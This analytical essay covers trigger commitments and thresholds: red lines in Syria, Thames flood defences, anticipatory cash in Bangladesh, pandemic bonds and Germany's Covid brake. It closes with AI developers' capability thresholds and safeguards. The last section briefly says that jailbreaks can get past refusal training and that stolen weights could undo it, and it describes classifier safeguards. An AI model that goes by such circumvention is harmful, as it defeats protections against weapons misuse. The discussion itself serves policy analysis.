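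Advanced AI raises a similar problem. A comment on *Smokey, this is not Nam*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a very large gap separates AI models that do extremely well on standard tests from those that endanger humanity. AI also improves through many small steps, and at different rates in different skills. A test score is easy to verify, but a threshold based on it could trigger the commitment years before any danger or not at all. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is available even earlier but is less closely tied to any particular harm.

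Manipulation becomes a problem when somebody gains from keeping the indicator low. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it to control something. A factory owner who has promised to close if pollution in the river reaches a stated level can install filters, but he can also move his outflow pipe downstream of the sensor. Both keep the reading low, and moving the pipe is cheaper. The sensor was probably quite a good guide to the state of the river before the promise, but the promise gave the owner a reason to make it misleading.

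Secrecy protects an indicator from manipulation but prevents outsiders from checking it. If a regulator publishes the place and time of every water sample in advance, a site's owner can make sure the water is clean there and then. If it publishes nothing, the owner can reasonably suspect the regulator of making up the result. Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus and pass mark before an exam and the questions after it. A regulator could likewise announce the threshold and method in advance, take samples at random, and publish all the samples afterwards.

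Another defence is to watch several indicators. Suppose each of two indicators catches 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe periods, and that their errors are independent. A trigger that fires when either one reaches its threshold catches 96% of dangers, with false alarms in 19% of safe periods. A trigger that requires both catches only 64%, with false alarms in 1%. The "either" rule makes more sense when the burden of acting is small compared with the loss. Real errors are rarely independent, though, and a factory owner who has learned to falsify one sensor's readings can probably falsify another's.

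### Several thresholds and a way back

With a single threshold, a group must start the whole response at once or do nothing, whereas a series of rising thresholds lets it begin with the cheap steps. In the earlier example, the response took 12 months and had to start when the indicator reached 8. Suppose the first four months are spent on planning, hiring and ordering equipment, and only the last eight are expensive. The group can then begin preparing at 8 and start the expensive part at 16. It will finish as early as before, but if the indicator stalls at 12, it will have paid only for the preparation.

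Schelling's advice to threaten many small responses instead of one large one supports the same design. But the steps could become a substitute for the response. A committee that has met, commissioned a study and bought equipment may feel that it has done enough, so each step should bring the next one closer, as packing the car does for the family.

The group also has to decide when a response ends. If it stops as soon as the indicator drops below a starting threshold of 8, monthly readings of 8.1, 7.9, 8.2 and 7.8 would make it start and stop twice in four months, although nothing important had changed. Thermostats avoid this by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. A group could start at 8 and stop only after three readings in a row below 6. The gap should be larger when readings are noisy or restarting is expensive.

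A fire rating can drop overnight, but some indicators never come back down. People who learn how to make a weapon, for example, rarely forget. If the response could end only when such an indicator fell, it would be permanent, and few people would agree to it. The group then has to base the end of the response on protection, for instance on whether new safeguards have passed a test it chose beforehand.

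An agreed end to the response also matters when the response is meant to influence someone. In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that a threat to shoot someone if they take another step works only if it also implies that they won't be shot if they stop. The factory owner has little reason to clean the river if the regulator might keep the factory closed anyway.

Finally, if a trigger hasn't fired, there may be no danger, or nobody may be taking the readings, or the danger may be growing somewhere the indicator doesn't measure. The people relying on the trigger can't tell which is true by waiting, so a commitment can include a *backstop date*, a fixed day on which a review is required if the trigger hasn't fired by then. Schelling makes the related point that demands for action need a deadline because "otherwise tomorrow never comes".

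At the review, people can check whether the indicator still tracks the danger and whether it is doubling faster than they assumed. Records of accidents and near misses help with this. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) suggests that monitoring AI incidents can supply the evidence for identifying, refining and enforcing limits on AI. People could also use the review to weaken the rule, so it is safer to let them lower the threshold immediately but raise it only after a delay.

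### Opponents who advance in small steps

When an opponent controls a gradual risk, they can choose the size of each step, and will choose one just too small to cause a reaction. In the earlier model of a moving baseline, people reacted only if the danger was more than 3 above what they were used to, and their baseline moved halfway to each new level. An opponent who knew this could raise the danger by 1.4 at every step indefinitely, because it would never be more than 2.8 above the baseline.

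These are called *salami tactics*. In *Salami Tactics*, Richard Maass (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to cut ever larger parts off their own party. Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon the parents are shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

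Schelling describes how governments do the same. A government stops a convoy or flies over a border, ready to call it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody does, it continues, and the earlier intrusions become a precedent. The tactic works best when there is no sharp division between a minor offence and a serious one. Maass adds that it is more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and when the aggressor can calm fears of further advances. It can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience was limited.

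A fixed threshold is a defence against gradual encroachment because it applies to the total, not just the latest step. But the defender has to persuade the opponent that it will enforce this threshold, unlike the last one. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then going to war over Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain that the Americans had misled them. A promise to stop them at the Mississippi would not be believable either, though he thinks the river is slightly more plausible than any other line between it and the continental divide.

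The river has an advantage over a line fifty miles to the west because both sides can identify it without discussion. A defender who retreats from an arbitrary line can always find another one nearby, but one who retreats from the river may have to go a long way back to reach the next obvious place to stop. "None" has the same advantage over "not many". Round numbers have some of it too, so it can be worth rounding a calculated threshold. Rounding down is safer when delay is the greater danger. In the lead-time example, lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 would add almost three months of warning, while raising it to 10 would remove almost six weeks.

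### Precise and vague lines

Diplomats call a publicly stated limit on an opponent's behaviour a *red line*. People have long argued about how exact these lines should be. According to Boulevard Extérieur's *"Red Lines" On Iran*, Iran might cross a line by accident if it is too vague, but a line that is too specific lets Iran do anything just short of it and leaves whoever drew it less freedom to choose a response. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, also argues against clear lines, because an opponent can use them to test whether the other side is willing to act. He thinks vague lines can deter too.

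Others favour vagueness. A contributor to The Hill recommends keeping any line broad enough for the other side to back down without losing much face. Schelling suggests that a country might benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting if it can't define its limits exactly, much as hidden traps can replace a reliable tripwire.

The best evidence supports precise thresholds. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) collects every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory without first getting the other side to agree. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island lying between two countries. Most borders are fairly clear, so grey areas were targeted disproportionately often. Countries may leave a border vague because they care less about what lies there, which would also make it an easier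 target. But in studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, Altman found governments looking for gaps in each other's lines that they could exploit without opening fire, which supports his explanation that the vagueness itself matters.

An opponent moving right up to a precise line is also less damaging than it sounds. Suppose real harm begins at 64 and the defender draws the line at 50. An opponent who stops at 49 has gained something, but the defender can tolerate it. This becomes a problem when the line is at the edge of what the defender can tolerate, or when the defender hasn't thought about what could happen just below it.

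People can also be precise about the line and vague about the response. In the North Atlantic Treaty, the members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America is an attack on them all, but each then takes the action it considers necessary. This keeps an opponent uncertain about the consequences of crossing the line but leaves little doubt about where it is. This approach suits threats better than promises to oneself, because a family that has promised to do "whatever seems necessary" at Extreme has done nothing to remove tonight's temptation. An American envoy was vague about both the line and the response in 2021, when he warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort" (quoted in Brewer and Miller, *A Redline for Iran?*). Nobody could have determined whether Iran had crossed that line.

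Some writers doubt that red lines help much in any form. Nigel Gould-Davies argues that they are nearly always soft and depend on circumstances, and that a government that worries too much about an opponent's red lines gives the opponent a reason to invent more. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) acknowledge that an adversary can ignore a red line, but don't think governments should give them up.

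### The American red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Obama whether he might use the American military to secure the country's chemical weapons. According to the White House transcript, Obama answered that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and would change his calculus. He later added that there would be "enormous consequences".

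This was incomplete as a trigger commitment. It named an indicator but left open whether moving the weapons was as serious as using them. Nobody can check a threshold of "a whole bunch", and a small attack could arguably fall short of it. Obama did not say what the response would be or who would decide that it was due. That December, The Japan Times' *How desperate is Damascus?* (2012) warned that "red lines often become red carpets", because they show an opponent how far it can go.

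In August 2013 Syrian forces attacked Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with the nerve agent sarin. Obama threatened air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but never launched them. Russia then helped arrange a deal in which President Bashar al-Assad joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up most of his stockpile. He later used chemical weapons again.

Scholars disagree about why the threat failed to prevent the attack and why Assad then agreed to disarm. *Dictators and Deterrence* argues that the threat lacked credibility because Syria had already ignored implicit American threats that spring and summer, and that the pledge to disarm probably owed more to events inside Syria. *Fighting for Credibility* argues instead that the diplomacy succeeded in large part because the United States had built a reputation by using force against Iraq between 1991 and 2003.

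Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf think both sides pay too much attention to credibility. In *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), they found that showing toughness and threatening air strikes were not enough to change Syria's behaviour. In a 2025 book, they argue that Assad cared most about staying in power and feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than American bombs. He also had no assurance that restraint would save him, because Obama had already called on him to step down. Russia could offer that assurance, which helps explain why a demand to disarm succeeded after a demand for restraint had failed.

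In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a review of the book, Quillen (2026) praises it but objects that Moran, Bowen and Knopf can choose whichever of three factors (credibility, motives and assurances) fits each outcome. If Assad used sarin, they can infer that he must have felt threatened. The end of the war also fits their explanation poorly. When rebels closed in on Damascus in late 2024, Assad's rule was in more danger than ever, yet he fell without using chemical weapons. Moran, Bowen and Knopf suggest that his army was too weak and the collapse too fast.

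It is hard to tell these explanations apart from a single case, and each is probably partly true. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) argue that the way the Americans carried out the policy needlessly harmed relations with France, but they avoid the question of whether the policy itself was wise.

The chlorine attacks in Syria show the consequences of the vague threshold more directly. Assad's forces used chlorine repeatedly, and other countries did little. Quillen writes that this left Assad wondering where the line was. In practice, he seriously risked air strikes only when he used sarin. That changed in 2018, when a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma and the United States, France and Britain bombed Syria in response. A line at any use of any chemical weapon would have been easier to recognise and defend than one somewhere between chlorine and sarin.

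Better wording would not have given Assad a reason to accept defeat, but it might have exposed a tension in Obama's position. He felt morally obliged to respond to chemical attacks but was very reluctant to intervene in Syria. If his staff had needed to write down a specific response in August 2012, they would have had to confront that tension a year before Ghouta, when he could still have chosen a smaller threat or none at all.

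## How triggers performed for floods and epidemics

Obama's red line had a vague threshold and no stated response. Governments and aid agencies that deal with floods and epidemics usually put both in writing, so their schemes are a better test of whether triggers work. Four of these schemes are documented in detail. The first is a plan for London's river defences that runs to the end of the century, and the second sent money to Bangladeshi families days before a flood peaked. In the third, the World Bank sold bonds that would pay poor countries in a pandemic. The fourth is a 2021 German law that imposed curfews wherever infections passed a set rate.

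### London's tidal defences

Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, watches for signs that London will need stronger defences against the sea. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports on ten indicators, starting with sea level. The agency checks them every five years and revises the plan at least every ten.

The clearest threshold is for the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates near Woolwich that closes to keep high tides and storm surges out of London. According to Brand and Haigh, closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave enough time for maintenance. As the sea rises, the Environment Agency will have to close the gates for more and more ordinary high tides. The agency says it plans to raise the river walls upstream so that the barrier can let higher tides through. It expects to replace the barrier eventually.

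The government approved the plan in 2012, but nobody has to build anything when an indicator reaches a given value. The agency reviews the evidence and moves the plan's deadlines, but it depends largely on others to meet them. Baroness Brown, who chaired the advisory group for the ten-year review, notes in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021) that the agency is responsible for only 12% of the estuary's over 3,000 flood defences.

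The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the plan's first full revision, in 2023, brought two deadlines forward.

| Task | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the barrier's long-term future | 2050 | 2040 |
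| Replace the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved even though the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had assumed. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that this rate gave no reason to change the barrier's replacement date. But the agency was having to close the barrier more often because the sea was higher, which suggested that the upstream walls might need raising before 2065. Someone who checked only the rate of rise could have missed the problem.

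On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than anticipated. Construction could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion, according to Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. If it does take 30 years, a decision at the 2040 deadline would produce a new barrier in 2070, at least ten years too late.

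The barrier may also reach its limit on closures early. It has closed about 221 times since 1982, an average of five times a year, although 50 of those closures came in 2013–14. Rosanes reports a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

The agency has avoided NASA's mistake with the O-rings by tightening its deadlines as evidence of strain built up, instead of accepting more strain. Whether anyone will meet those deadlines is much less certain. At a meeting described by the Institution of Civil Engineers, engineers and agency staff discussed whether dealing with so many riverbank owners would require new legislation. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012, and that figure predates the officials' £20 billion estimate for the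 barrier alone. Nobody can yet measure how much flood damage the plan has prevented, because most of the major works are still to come.

### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

In July 2020 the UN's World Food Programme used forecasts of water flow on the Jamuna River to decide when to send money to poor families. The threshold was a flood of a size that comes about once in five years. According to the Center for Global Development, a forecast ten days ahead started the preparations, and a second, five days ahead, released the cash. Each family would receive 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone, enough for two weeks' food.

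Officials had made the important decisions before the forecasts came. According to the United Nations' *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the senior UN official in Bangladesh and the agencies involved endorsed the plan on 25 June, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved it the next day. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* recounts that the forecast reached the first threshold on 4 July, which automatically released funds to the agencies. It reached the second on 11 July, and within five days WFP had paid almost 23,000 households a total of about $1.2 million. If the approval had come two weeks later, the agencies would have had no money to act when the forecast reached the first threshold.

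Anticipation Hub reports that the payments reached families 100 days earlier than WFP's aid had after the 2019 floods, and that they were the fastest in the history of the UN's emergency fund. Evaluators compared households that received the cash with similar households that didn't. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* reports that those with the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating, 12% more likely to evacuate and 17% more likely to move their livestock to safety.

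This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also compared early cash with no cash, and the same money would probably have helped families eat better even if it had arrived later. The evacuation results are better evidence for acting early, because money that arrives after a flood can't help anyone leave before it.

The Bangladesh Red Crescent ran a separate scheme that summer with a different threshold, at least a 50% chance of a one-in-ten-year flood lasting three days. A forecast met that threshold on 24 June. By 4 July the Red Crescent had given the same sum to 3,789 households, well over two weeks before the peak, according to Anticipation Hub. But forecasters expected the flood to affect 3.7 million people, so the money reached fewer than 1% of them.

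Newer evidence is also favourable. In October 2022 WFP sent $117 each to about 12,500 households in Nepal after forecasts reached the threshold, and studied the effects with a randomised trial. WFP concludes from evaluations in Nepal and Bangladesh that acting early improved food security and mental health and made families less likely to cope in harmful ways. It also warns that helping people before a disaster can make it harder to identify who will need help most.

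False alarms do less damage in schemes like these than in evacuation warnings. A family that receives $53 before a flood that never comes has no reason to refuse the next payment. The donors have spent at the wrong time, but the money still goes to very poor people.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, donors wanted to get money to poor countries before an outbreak spread out of control. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds for this purpose. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Insurance companies provided another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps.

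The indicators were counts of cases and deaths. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for Covid-19, and the outbreak had to meet all of them:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory or other confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
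- exponential growth in the number of cases in the borrowing countries.

A coronavirus outbreak could trigger a payment of up to $195.84 million, made up of all of the $150 million in the riskier class of cover and only a sixth of the $275 million in the more cautious class. AIR Worldwide, an independent firm, judged whether the outbreak had met the conditions. A steering body then divided up the money, and only the donor countries (Australia, Germany and Japan) had votes on that body.

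Covid-19 had far exceeded the required numbers of cases and deaths by the time it met the 12-week condition on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis. It first met the growth condition on 31 March, but AIR needed data from the following week to calculate the rate and did not confirm the result until 17 April. Ten days later, the steering body allocated the full amount to 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. All the money had arrived by 30 September. The strict conditions account for only part of the delay, since confirmation came nearly 16 weeks after the outbreak began and distributing all the money took another 24 weeks.

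The WSJ's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reported that disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the lag. The World Bank replies that the money came early in the pandemic for the countries concerned, since the poorest had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions. Those figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, which fits the end of March. By 17 April the world had over two million. The low count is also weak evidence that the virus had barely reached these countries, because many could do little testing.

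The best defence of the conditions is that investors would not have accepted looser ones at the same price. The riskier class already cost donors 11.5% a year, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). It didn't pay until April, so faster cover would presumably have cost more. The payout of $195.84 million also exceeded the $107.2 million donors put in as premiums, but only because a pandemic arrived within three years.

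This defence explains why the conditions were strict, but it doesn't show that donors needed bonds. The same facility had a cash fund whose steering body could approve payments without waiting for the bonds' conditions to be met. In 2018 and 2019 the fund gave $61.4 million to fight Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the money arrived within days of approval. The insurance paid nothing for the second outbreak, although the World Bank had assessed it for a possible payment. If donors had put their premiums into the cash fund instead, they would have had less money for Covid-19 but could have spent it in January 2020. The World Bank didn't renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

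### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's main indicator for Covid restrictions was the *seven-day incidence*, the number of new infections reported in a week per 100,000 people. The federal emergency brake, a law of April 2021, set the threshold at 100. If a city or district exceeded this for three days in a row, restrictions began two days later. The Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* describes a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., a rule that a household could meet only one other person, and the closure of many shops and all gyms and theatres. Schools had to close at a rate of 165. The restrictions ended two days after the rate stayed below the threshold for five working days in a row.

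In May 2020 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's states set the threshold for far-reaching measures at 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people, based on an estimate of how many cases officials could handle. Merkel explained that local health offices had teams of five for every 20,000 people and could trace chains of infection up to that rate, according to *Zur Herleitung und Bedeutung des Inzidenzwertes* (2021), by the German parliament's research service. At that rate, each team would receive ten new cases a week, or two per team member. In February 2021 the leaders chose a lower threshold, 35, for the next step in reopening because they were worried about new variants. Merkel pointed out that exponential growth soon turns 35 into 50, and the lead-time formula rests on the same reasoning. Frank Ulrich Montgomery, the chairman of the World Medical Association, objected that 50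 was an administrative figure with no scientific basis.

In April the health ministry justified the threshold of 100 partly as double the earlier figure of 50. It also said that health offices could no longer trace contacts effectively above 100, the same reason Merkel had given for 50. The offices may have improved since then, but the unchanged justification could also mean that people had got used to higher numbers. The school threshold looks more like a political bargain. The draft law had set it at 200 before politicians lowered it to 165, The Local reported. The national rate at the time was 165.3, according to a fact sheet published by Silvia Breher (2021), a member of parliament.

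The brake was automatic because a voluntary version had failed. State leaders had agreed on shutdown measures with Merkel, but many didn't put them in place or interpreted them loosely, as AFP's *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021) reported. Under the new law, infection rates published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, triggered the restrictions without a politician having to order them.

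In November 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the curfew and the limits on meetings. *Federal pandemic emergency brake I* (2021) accepted that parliament had good grounds to see incidence as the earliest warning of rising infections, and that it had discretion to set the threshold at 100. The court was deciding whether that threshold was lawful, and a different one could also have been lawful.

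The law also came late. Infections had been rising since mid-February, and the national rate was well above 100 before the brake took effect on 24 April. At first, people in many districts could use the threshold mainly to tell when the restrictions would end.

In the first week, night-time movement fell by 12 percentage points more in districts under curfew than in other districts, according to the federal statistics office (Destatis, *Night-time mobility going down 12 percentage points more with curfew imposed*, 2021). It is harder to say how far this reduced infections. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues, 2021) compared changes in case rates across all 16 states before and after the brake took effect on 24 April. Case rates fell steeply and uniformly afterwards, but growth had begun to slow about three weeks earlier,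 around Easter. In those weeks, cases grew more slowly in states with strict limits on contact than in states with moderate ones. In Hamburg, which already had hard restrictions and a curfew, the brake made no significant difference.

This suggests that strict rules worked and that the brake helped mainly by extending them to states that had not imposed them. But vaccination was also speeding up, and schools had changed how they tested children. Schuppert and colleagues think vaccination can't explain the whole fall, because infections also dropped sharply among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had yet benefited from it. A later official study, *StopptCOVID-Studie*, could assess many restrictions only in combination, because governments had tightened and relaxed them at nearly the same times.

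Küchenhoff and Günther, in *Stellungnahme zu COVID-19-Eindämmungsmaßnahmen unter Berücksichtigung von epidemiologischen Parametern*, objected to using reported cases as the main criterion for COVID-19 restrictions because the data were inaccurate and biased, and public holidays disrupted reporting. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, warned that the people who took tests were not a random sample. A district that tested less would therefore report a lower rate even if it had just as many infections. European ministers partly addressed this with a traffic-light system for travel that combined case rates with the share of tests that came back positive. But a rule with several indicators is harder for the public to follow, and experts disagreed about which ones to use.

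The national rate had fallen to 35 by 1 June, according to GTAI's *Emergency Brake Measures Show Way Out of Coronavirus Crisis* (2021), and the law lapsed on 30 June. Erwin Rüddel, chair of parliament's health committee, had wanted to keep it. He argued in The Local's *Germany's emergency brake 'set to expire' in June amid low Covid figures* (2021) that the brake would restrict nobody while rates stayed low and would allow a quick response if they rose. Without it, politicians would have to agree on restrictions again in the middle of the next wave.

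### Comparing the four schemes

The schemes differ in how early their indicators gave warning, whether money or legal authority was ready, and whether the response began automatically.

| Scheme | Warning before the harm | Money or authority ready? | Automatic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Decades | Only in part | No | Earlier deadlines, with most major works still to come |
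| Cash in Bangladesh | Up to ten days | Yes | Yes | Payment before the flood peaked |
| Pandemic bonds | None, since payment required 250 deaths | Yes | Payment yes, allocation no | Money arrived between April and September 2020 |
| German emergency brake | Some, before hospitals filled | Yes, from April 2021 | Yes | Infections fell, but had begun to slow earlier |

Bangladesh had all three advantages and the clearest success. The bonds had money ready and an automatic payment, but their indicator depended on deaths, so it moved too late for the money to help contain the outbreak. London has the longest warning of the four, but the agency that receives it can't make most of the owners build anything. On this evidence, a trigger is of limited use unless its indicator gives early warning and those who receive the warning have the means to act.

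But other differences might explain the results just as well. The payments in Bangladesh were cheap, and nobody had much reason to oppose them. Investors lost $132.5 million when the pandemic bonds paid out, German shopkeepers lost customers, and riverside landowners in London may have to give up land or pay for higher walls. People with influence will try harder to weaken or delay a response when they stand to lose more from it. The bond investors did this openly by demanding strict terms in return for their money.

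Comparisons within each scheme are more informative because fewer things differ. WFP's aid reached the same country 100 days sooner in 2020 than in 2019, after it had arranged the money and the decision in advance. In Germany, state leaders failed to apply measures they had agreed to, and a law then applied similar measures without requiring their decision. The World Bank's cash fund suggests that automatic release isn't always needed, since a committee with money in hand paid for the Ebola response within days of approval. Automatic release may matter mainly when the people who would otherwise decide have reasons to delay, as the German state leaders did.

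These four cases don't show which feature matters most. The three schemes with money or authority ready also had automatic triggers, while the fourth had neither an automatic trigger nor most of the money, so comparing their results can't separate the effects of the two features. The outcomes aren't comparable either, because they were missed meals in one evaluation, infections in another, and only a set of new dates so far in London.

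The pandemic bonds show that ready money and an automatic payment don't guarantee timely help, and the Thames plan shows that even decades of warning may not lead to construction. These cases can't show how often triggers succeed, because the schemes are unusually well documented and all led to some action. To estimate that, researchers would also need to study schemes whose thresholds were never reached, including any disasters those schemes missed.

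## How AI companies set triggers, and what happened as models approached them

An AI company controls its own models, so it can add safeguards or hold a model back whenever it likes, but it can't reliably measure how dangerous a model is. The Environment Agency has the opposite problem, because it can measure the sea but can't make most of the owners of London's flood defences raise them. A family in Victoria can look up the fire rating, but there is no equivalent rating for whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, and the companies have had to invent the tests while building the models.

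### The original design

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes how an if-then commitment should work. A developer names a capability that would create a serious risk, which he calls a *tripwire capability*, and tests whether a model is near it. If it is, certain safeguards must be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer delays release or stops development until they are.

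His main example is a model that can advise people on chemical or biological weapons as an expert would. Few people have this expertise or know someone who would share it, so a model that offered it to everyone could greatly increase the number of people able to build such a weapon. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

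Karnofsky's example then requires two kinds of protection. First, the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this with carefully worded prompts, called *jailbreaks*. Second, the company must protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy could undo the refusal training. A company that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

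Testing for the tripwire is harder than describing it. Karnofsky lists several methods, starting with the most informative and ending with the most practical:

- In an ideal experiment, determined people without expertise would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody could run this experiment.
- A laboratory version would use a harmless substitute and test the hardest steps. It would still be slow and expensive.
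- A human expert could play the part of a future model and advise participants by chat. This would show where people most need help, and researchers could turn the transcripts into automated tests.
- The quickest method is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering them is easier than advising on a real project, so a model that does badly would probably be a poor adviser.

Most tests in 2024 were of the quick kind. They can underestimate a model that would do better with different prompts or tools, or overestimate one that has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin by acting when the tests show a model is getting close.

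Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a margin equal to a sixfold scale-up of its models. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some tests. The company thought these lapses had created very little risk. To avoid rushed work, it began testing every six months instead of every three, but less frequent testing reduces lead time.

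### What the frameworks and laws require

Under its 2024 framework, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction. It could release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could further develop only those that rated high or below. Google DeepMind's framework that year set "critical capability levels" and listed possible safeguards, but let the company choose among them case by case. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause work on it or take extra precautions. OpenAI's framework was closer to a complete trigger commitment because it fixed more of the response in advance.

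Anthropic originally tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was stricter, while the company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The current version of Anthropic's policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company recommends for the whole industry. Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons.

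| Threshold | What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (known weapons) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
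| CB-2 (new weapons) | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make a similar argument that covers well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation at CB-1. At CB-2 it promises less than it recommends, because in February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause. It describes both thresholds in words, without setting a value on any indicator or specifying which test results would count as reaching them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify this in much detail because AI is developing so quickly.

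Governments have begun to make such frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act call on frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Companies that sign the EU code also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But developers still have a lot of freedom over where to set their thresholds, and California's law allows them to rewrite a framework they find too demanding.

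### The activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used for a release before, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic explained at the time that its rule required the safeguards for models that had reached a threshold and also for models it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Claude Opus 4 was in the second group because Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low.

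The evidence triggered the safeguards because the rule required proof of safety, and it would not have done so if the rule had required proof of danger. Requiring proof of safety makes sense when precautions are a small burden compared with the possible loss.

Anthropic also started early, publishing a plan for the safeguards in October 2024. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began to implement them when its latest model did not yet require them. The plan included *classifiers*, separate AI models that read requests and replies as they appear and block dangerous ones. These were backed up by a slower system for analysing conversations in more depth and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Vetted users with a good reason could get looser restrictions.

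In the same month as the activation, however, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. An amendment on 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been reasonable, since a company can hardly run without trusting some of its engineers, but Anthropic was free to weaken its own commitment just as it came due.

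Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy. He believes that without something very much like it, the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks about weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure partners offering the models on other platforms used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, kept track of decisions that affected it.

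Publishing a report on the safeguards helped too. When staff later considered loosening a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

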